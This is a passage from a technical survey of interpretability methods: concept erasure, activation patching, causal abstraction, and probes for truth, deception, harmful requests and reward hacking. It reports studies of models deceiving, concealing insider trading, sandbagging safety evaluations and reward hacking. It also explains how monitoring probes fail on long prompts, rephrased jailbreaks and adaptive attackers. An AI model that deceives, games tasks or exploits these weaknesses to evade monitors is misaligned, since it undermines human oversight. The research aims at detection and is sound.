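The fraction estimates how far the vector lies towards one class, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. Afterwards both classes have the same average vector, and no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the state. Among methods that use a linear map plus a constant, LEACE does this with the smallest expected squared change to the vectors, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). If the researcher knows the label of every input, a second formula in *LEACE* shifts each class so that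 its average equals the overall average, which changes the vectors even less.

Neither formula removes all trace of the property. A nonlinear probe may still find it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank the two classes well. Suppose that after erasure some linear score is always 0 for English texts, while for French texts it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both classes average 0, but a random French text scores higher than a random English one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

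*Amnesic probing*, a method from Elazar and colleagues (2020), uses erasure as a causal test. The researcher erases the property at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Erasing any directions can do some damage, so the researcher also erases the same number of random directions and compares the results. If erasing the French directions does much more damage, the network uses something in them.

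Erasing one property from a network's state can also alter another that the network does use. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones, the second is 1 for newspaper articles and −1 for novels, and the output depends only on the second. The languages are equally common, but 90% of the French texts are newspaper articles, compared with 10% of the English ones. Erasing the language with LEACE sets the first number to 0, subtracts 0.8 from the second for French texts and adds 0.8 to it for English ones. A French newspaper article moves from (1, 1) to (0, 0.2), so the output changes even though the network never used the language.

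Iterative projection does more harm here. After it removes the first number, a new probe can still predict the language from the second with 90% accuracy, so the method removes the second number too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the state and a second label. This helps only if the researcher knows which second label to protect.

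### Interchange interventions

The tests so far examine one property at a time, while *causal abstraction* tests a hypothesis about a whole computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each intermediate variable to a part of the network's state, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect on the network's output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's.

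*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four inputs. The answer is yes if $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. One candidate algorithm first computes whether $x_1 = x_2$ ($a$) and whether $x_3 = x_4$ ($b$), then checks whether $a$ equals $b$.

In an *interchange intervention*, we take a base input for which $a$ is true and $b$ is false, so the answer is no, and a second input for which $a$ is false. If we insert the second input's value of $a$ into the algorithm's run on the base input, both variables are false and the answer becomes yes. We then make the corresponding change in the network, replacing the part of its state assigned to $a$ with the same part from its run on the second input. If the network also outputs yes, it matches the algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of such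 swaps for which the two outputs match.

A variable rarely corresponds to a few individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore rotates the state and assigs some of the new coordinates to each variable. Gradient descent finds the rotation that makes the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. DAS has adjustable weights, like a probe, so researchers have to score it on new inputs.

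| Test | Change to the state | Comparison | What a positive result supports | What could explain a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Remove the directions that predict a property | Erasing random directions | The behaviour depends on something in those directions | The network doesn't use the property there, or it has another copy or a nonlinear code |
| Activation patching | Replace a vector with one from another input | No patch, or a patch from an unrelated input | Some difference between the two inputs affects the output from this location | The location doesn't matter, or information elsewhere overrides the patch |
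| Steering | Add a direction at a chosen strength | No addition, or a random direction of the same length | Later layers respond to this direction | Wrong direction, layer or strength, or later layers ignore it |
| Interchange intervention | Replace the part assigned to one variable | The algorithm's output after the same swap | The algorithm predicts the effects of the swaps tested | Wrong algorithm, wrong location or a failed search |

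### A pathway the network never used

DAS and related methods patch only part of a vector, which can be as little as a single direction. If $v$ is a unit vector in that direction, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the network doesn't use the feature at that location. A state of two numbers, $h = (c, d)$, can show why. The first number, $c$, is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and nothing later in the network reads it. The second, $d$, is always 0, and the output equals $d$, so the output is 0 for every input.

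Now we patch along the direction (1, 1), from a state with $c = 1$ into one with $c = -1$. The unit vector is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the two states' projections on it are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. They differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so the output follows the feature perfectly. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first number to change the second number, which affects the output. Patching either number alone leaves the output at 0, because patching along (1, 0) changes only the first number, and patching along (0, 1) changes nothing, since $d$ is 0 in both states.

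The example suggests two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that lies in the null space of the next weights, here (1, 0), and patches along what remains. The second replaces the whole vector. In the example, both leave the output at 0.

Makelov and colleagues applied these checks to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to select the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in two places between these groups of heads, the residual stream after layer 8 and the layer 8 feed-forward block, which had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

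Each score below is the average percentage by which a patch reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A score above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
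| The null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, and the one in the feed-forward block fails both. The residual stream has no exact null space here, so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that three of the later heads ignore. A feed-forward block in this model has 3,072 activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions in which activations can vary without changing what the block adds. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

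### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that activations naturally vary in ways that the next weights ignore, so even a direction that the network does use will usually overlap with the null space.

They illustrate this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. Its state is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third number carries the input to the output. Yet 80% of the squared length of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ lies in the null space. Overlap with the null space therefore isn't enough to show an illusion.

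Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space check would wrongly reject this direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but they calculate that patching without the null-space part gives only 1.8. They get 1.8 by using the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling the remaining part to unit length gives a state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the direction passes the check. The direction (1, 1, 0), which Makelov and colleagues built as an example of the illusion, also passes. The check can't distinguish the two directions in this small network because removing the null-space part of either one leaves the same line.

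The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in GPT-2's feed-forward block. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure, noting that a logit difference can halve without any visible effect, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 began with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. The patch lowered those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one block.

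Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object, more convincingly, that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts and was never tested on other pairs. Each search may have found only a direction that forces one particular answer.

The strongest evidence about the feed-forward block is that replacing its whole vector did not make the model any more likely to choose the wrong name. If the block normally passed on the signal, the replacement should have had some effect. Two signals in the block could cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in every block where such a direction exists. Both groups agree about the residual stream, where DAS directions changed the answer 70% to 75% of the time.

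### Unusual states and backup pathways

The state (0, 1) in the two-number example never occurs in an ordinary run, because $d$ is always 0. An intervention that creates such a state shows how the later layers would respond to it, but that response may be irrelevant to how the network normally works. Strong steering or replacing a vector with zeros can also create such states. Patching in a whole vector from a real run is safer, but it can still create unusual combinations, such as a newline vector that encodes "fear" after a line that ends in "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information at the newline in Gemma-3-27B might affect the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially.

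Interventions can also miss information that the network uses, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page on probes, interprets a successful probe and a patch with no effect as information that is present but not used, which is reasonable only as a first guess. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on normally inactive components that take over when someone disables another component. Suppose two heads each copy the right name and the output needs only one of them. Disabling either head alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

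Ma and Rui's search for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline shows how this can happen. Patching any single head in Gemma-3-27B had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the three that attended most strongly from the newline to the last word. When they patched the top five together, 46% of second lines followed the new rhyme. The figure rose to 57% in a stricter test that changed only what these heads received from the last word. That is about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the newline's entire vector at the best layer.

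The tutorial also describes the opposite case, where a linear probe fails but patching the same place works, for example because the network uses a nonlinear code.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not identify the algorithm that a network runs. DAS allows only rotations and reflections of the state. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when the map from the state to the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, provided that:

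- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- the network's state at every layer differs for any two inputs;
- at every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second condition is the injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. It makes the theorem less surprising, because a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the state and then compute any variable of any algorithm from that input. The third condition guarantees that, after a swap, some state leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can produce that state. The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, much as the hidden layer of a powerful probe can compute an exclusive or.

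The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps and scored them on held-out data. On the equality task, these maps achieved an IIA above 80% with a network whose weights were still random.

They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. The nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410M model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most powerful map fitted it almost perfectly at every step. A linear map came close to 100% IIA only once the model had learned the task.

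In this experiment, only the linear map distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't. But a linear map may miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how powerful the map should be, and compare this problem to the unresolved argument about powerful probes. An IIA score, like a probe's accuracy, therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what kind of map produced it.

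Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list nearly all the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed the exclusive or of two inputs. A network could do this by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or by checking whether "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 different formulas for exclusive or that use only "and", "or" and "not", with at most three levels of nesting.

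They first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of each part's units as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might compute their intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, across 159 different mappings in total.

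Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one, because several were equally simple.

These networks are far smaller than any language model, and a task with only four basic inputs rules out few explanations. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that fewer fit a network with more complex behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 perfect subnetworks in its last few layers but could not search the rest.

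How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute between Makelov's group and Wu's was partly about that purpose. If the aim is to predict or control the output, a direction that reliably changes it is useful, even if the network normally produces the output another way. But if the aim is to find out whether a network computes "A and B" on the way to its answer, a perfect score isn't enough, because two algorithms can both score 100% when only one of them includes that step.

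## Does a probe measure the same thing on new data?

Researchers usually name a probe after its training labels, so one trained to separate true statements from false ones is called a "truth probe". But the probe may have learned a shortcut. For example, a probe meant to detect French may detect newspaper style instead. The name is therefore only a hypothesis, which researchers test by trying the probe on data that differ from the training data in some relevant way. Such a difference is called a *distribution shift*.

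A good result on such data can support the modest claim that the score predicts the label on inputs like those in the test, which may be all a company needs for a filter. It can also support the more ambitious claim that the model represents the concept the label names. If the ambitious claim is true, the score should keep tracking the concept when the topic, wording and format change.

### Truth and the word "not"

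Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They built most of them from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by substituting a number from another row. They trained a small nonlinear probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. On OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model, the probe averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities and companies. The best average for Llama 2 7B was 83%. A classifier of the same design scored only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, so the wording alone gave little indication of whether a statement was true.

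Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights and added the word "not" to some of the statements. Accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts but only 37–41% on their negations, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negations, because it would have given the same answer with or without the word, so these probes did respond to "not", but not enough. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

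A probe can score below chance on new data, as an example with a two-number state shows. The first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the statement mentions things that often occur together, such as Paris and France, and −2 if it doesn't. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 2), and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −2). Subtracting the false state from the true one gives a probe with weights (2, 4), which classifies both statements correctly. But "Paris is not in France" gives (−1, 2), and the probe's score is −2 + 8 = 6, so it wrongly calls the statement true. It also wrongly calls "Paris is not in Japan" false.

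If the training set contains all four statements, the average true state is (1, 0) and the average false state is (−1, 0). The weights become (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested an explanation of this kind in *The Geometry of Truth* and tested the remedy on Llama 2 models. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Statements about number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common besides being true or false, so this result is much better evidence for the ambitious claim than success on a new set of cities would be.

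They also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. For the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability the 70B model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89, because the correct translation is usually more probable even after "does not mean", where it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

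In an intervention experiment, Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction while it judged whether Spanish statements were true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepted true ones. In the 13B model, the direction given by the difference between average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negations, scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33, although both probes were about equally accurate. But the difference between average activations for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, perhaps because truth and probability are so closely correlated in these statements. An intervention can therefore change the model's answer as predicted even when the direction is mislabeled.

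The accuracies from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are old and training on opposites helps with negation. The labels are still a problem, because researchers can label a statement only if they are confident that it is true or false, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and socially acceptable. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for any of these properties could score very well. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their own simple, uncontroversial statements.

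Doing without labels doesn't solve this. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. It minimises the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both terms. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would also satisfy them, because the probability of any proposition and the probability of its negation add up to 1.

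Later work has also questioned whether a probe should sort statements into only true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two classes.

### Deception is harder to label

Even a truth probe that works perfectly can't reliably detect deception. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" after being asked to answer incorrectly. The statement is false, but the model is following instructions. A true statement can also mislead, as when someone who broke a vase yesterday says "I haven't touched it today". Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them could reliably deceive without saying anything false. A correct truth probe would classify such statements as true.

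In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes directly on deception, using Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the design and reuses it on a smaller model. Each training pair contains two copies of the same true fact, cut off five words before the end. One copy comes after an instruction to be honest, and the other after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe uses only the activations for the fact, so the words it covers are identical in both classes.

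A text-only classifier given only those words would score exactly 50%. But attention can carry the instruction into the activations, so a probe that scores 100% might be detecting an intention to deceive, or only that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues interpret the difference as the model's intent to finish the fact deceptively.

The test data help distinguish these explanations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on transcripts in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Of the probe types they compared, logistic regression best separated deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts. Bajwa and Poesio's tests include 27 scenarios in which the question and answer stay the same and only the background information determines whether the answer is honest or deceptive. They also use 371 role-playing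 scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a character has a reason to lie and the answers differ. A probe that succeeds on both kinds of test can't depend only on one fixed instruction or on the wording of the answer.

*Rift* (2026) shows why testing a probe on a new topic is not enough to establish what it measures. The paper trained a probe on honest and false answers to 12 questions about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 every time. But the false answers followed the same template in every subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template instead of deception.

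Training probes on more varied data can help with such shortcuts. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that ordinary deception probes were fragile in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. After Kumar added different writing styles to the training data, the probes' average AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979 to 0.983 in the 4B and 27B models. Larger models had seemed harder to probe under the original training, which Kumar also attributes to the narrow data.

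One probe may not cover everything that people call deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing a separate probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results, though experiments on synthetic data suggested that someone who knew the type in advance could reach it. The wording of the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, but wording shouldn't matter if every probe had found the same concept.

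All these scores depend on labels that may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. A false answer could come from an error, an instruction or a role the model is playing, and the transcript often fits more than one of these. If researchers tell the model to lie, they may get obedience instead of strategic deception. If they wait for deception to occur without instructions, they have to infer the model's intention from its behaviour, which the probe was supposed to make unnecessary. Smith and colleagues judge several workarounds useful but insufficient on their own.

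A deception probe should also beat simpler methods. In lie-detection tests that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which reached 0.88, was to fine-tune a model for honesty and then ask it the same kind of question, without using a probe.

### Harmful requests and alarming words

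Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, but they often contain telltale words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were at least 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

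The probes did much worse on other datasets. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. A badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain this, because one probe for the 27B Gemma model scored some harmless prompts higher than every malicious prompt in HarmBench. It flagged about 10% of the benign prompts in a new dataset but none of the malicious ones in HarmBench. Its malicious training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its benign ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. A probe that had partly learned to tell questions from instructions could produce this pattern.

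Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

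This is strong evidence that these particular probes are misnamed. It doesn't show that the models fail to represent harmfulness, because training can produce a probe that ignores that representation if phrasing alone separates the training examples. Better training data might produce a different probe.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which makes the shortcut harder to use because its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. Tsatsos always held out a safe type of prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text-only classifier in the table uses sequences of three to five characters.

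| Input to the classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B activations | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B activations | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B activations | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B activations | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detect something that the text classifier misses, but on OR-Bench their advantage shrinks to 0.03 for Llama and 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so most of their false alarms came from harmless requests that sound dangerous. Apparently, they respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. However, OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

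Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Reporting only the AUROC would hide this failure.

### The same probe on a new model

The data can also stay the same while the model changes. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to two models built from the original one: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In these models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

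If the two classes formed equally round clouds and the rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, or 87% for a rotation of 30°. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than $\cos\theta$ in every case. Part of the rotation was probably in the probe's null space, where it can't affect the score. A probe can therefore keep working, and even give the same score, after the representation has rotated. False alarms still increased, and with the same threshold, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts in the reasoning models.

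### Probes in Gemini

A filter needs only the modest claim, as long as its developers test it on the kinds of input it will receive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The developers tested them on ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions, conversations that gradually become malicious, very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards).

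Long prompts caused the most dramatic failure. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j.$$

When a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, a 90-token attack hidden in 900,000 tokens of code gets only one ten-thousandth of the weight. One such probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but then a few misleading tokens among hundreds of thousands can cause a false alarm. One probe that did this caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

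The architecture that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small network first processes each token's activations and computes a score $v_j$ and a positive weight $a_j$. The probe then takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

An attack can dominate its own window however long the rest of the prompt is, but a single odd token usually can't dominate a window. The full version uses ten sets of scores and weights.

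| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly generated jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Highest token score (20 sets) | 82.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
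| Selected probe with ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but did nearly as well as one trained on long prompts at 22 times the cost. It also came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

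Kramár and colleagues then combined the two classifiers, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. With 8% of the prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. It is good evidence that probes are useful as low-compute filters, but not that the probe has found the concept of a cyberattack. The selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

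### Rare events and false alarms

Even a probe with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts containing 100 attacks, it would catch 95 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless prompts, so only about 1 in 106 of its alarms would be real.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are positive, the probe detects a fraction $r$ of them and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

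$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

At this prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be real. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on prevalence. A probe with the original error rates has an AUROC of about 0.998 if the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread.

A second classifier can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it flags about 90 of the 95 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. But the two may make similar mistakes, especially if alarming words trigger both. To test for this, researchers have to run the second classifier on the harmless prompts that the first one flagged, because a random sample of harmless prompts would contain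 few such prompts.

### Reward hacking

A much larger share of a probe's alarms are correct when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended, in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents. If reward hacking occurred in half of runs, a probe with the error rates from the last example would be right in 99% of its alarms.

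Goodfire built probes from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes worked well on data outside their training set and caught cases missed by a language model that monitored the agents' written reasoning. If independent tests confirm this, the probes would be useful monitors regardless of what their scores represent.

The title makes the ambitious claim that the models "know". To support it, Goodfire looked for the internet texts with the highest scores on this direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. The training examples were code, so a direction that only detected some quirk of that code would be unlikely to pick out such texts. But these texts discuss cheating without being examples of it, so the direction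 might represent the topic, which would often come up when an agent exploits a test but also when it decides not to.

Two kinds of run would help to show whether a probe detects reward hacking or just discussion of flaws in tests. In the first, an agent discusses a flaw in the test at length and then solves the task properly. In the second, it exploits the flaw while describing its work as routine. A probe for the topic should score the first run higher, and a probe for reward hacking should score the second higher.

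## What do methods that find features without labels leave out?

A probe can test only for properties that somebody thought to label. Methods without labels avoid this limitation, but they still need a rule for choosing what to report. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation vector from a few features. A newer method from Anthropic finds directions that make particular words more likely. A method can leave out a feature that scores poorly under its rule, even if the network depends on that feature.

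### Variance and importance

PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first $k$ directions reconstruct the vectors with less squared error than any other $k$ directions.

Suppose a network's state consists of two independent numbers. The first is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and the network outputs "yes" when the second is positive. The variances are 100 and 1, so the first principal component is the first number, and it explains 99% of the variance. If we keep only that component, we lose the number that determines the output. A number's effect on the output depends on the weights that later layers apply to it as well as on how much it varies, and variance measures only the latter.

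Trained networks can have the same imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%, although each answer required only a weighted sum at that point.

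When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, a network's answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers about the hard feature were at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Yet the network used both features, since adding or subtracting a vector for either one reversed its answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, because that feature's two values were closer together.

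Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since training a network on the hard feature first reduced it. The rest arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways, which can spread the feature's variance over several intermediate patterns. The imbalance disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to that feature's four inputs.

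A feature's variance also increased if the feature was common in the training data, had many possible values or, in transformers, came early in the output. But the bias didn't always favour easy features. In one experiment with images, a residual network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. We therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that weak directions represent difficult features.

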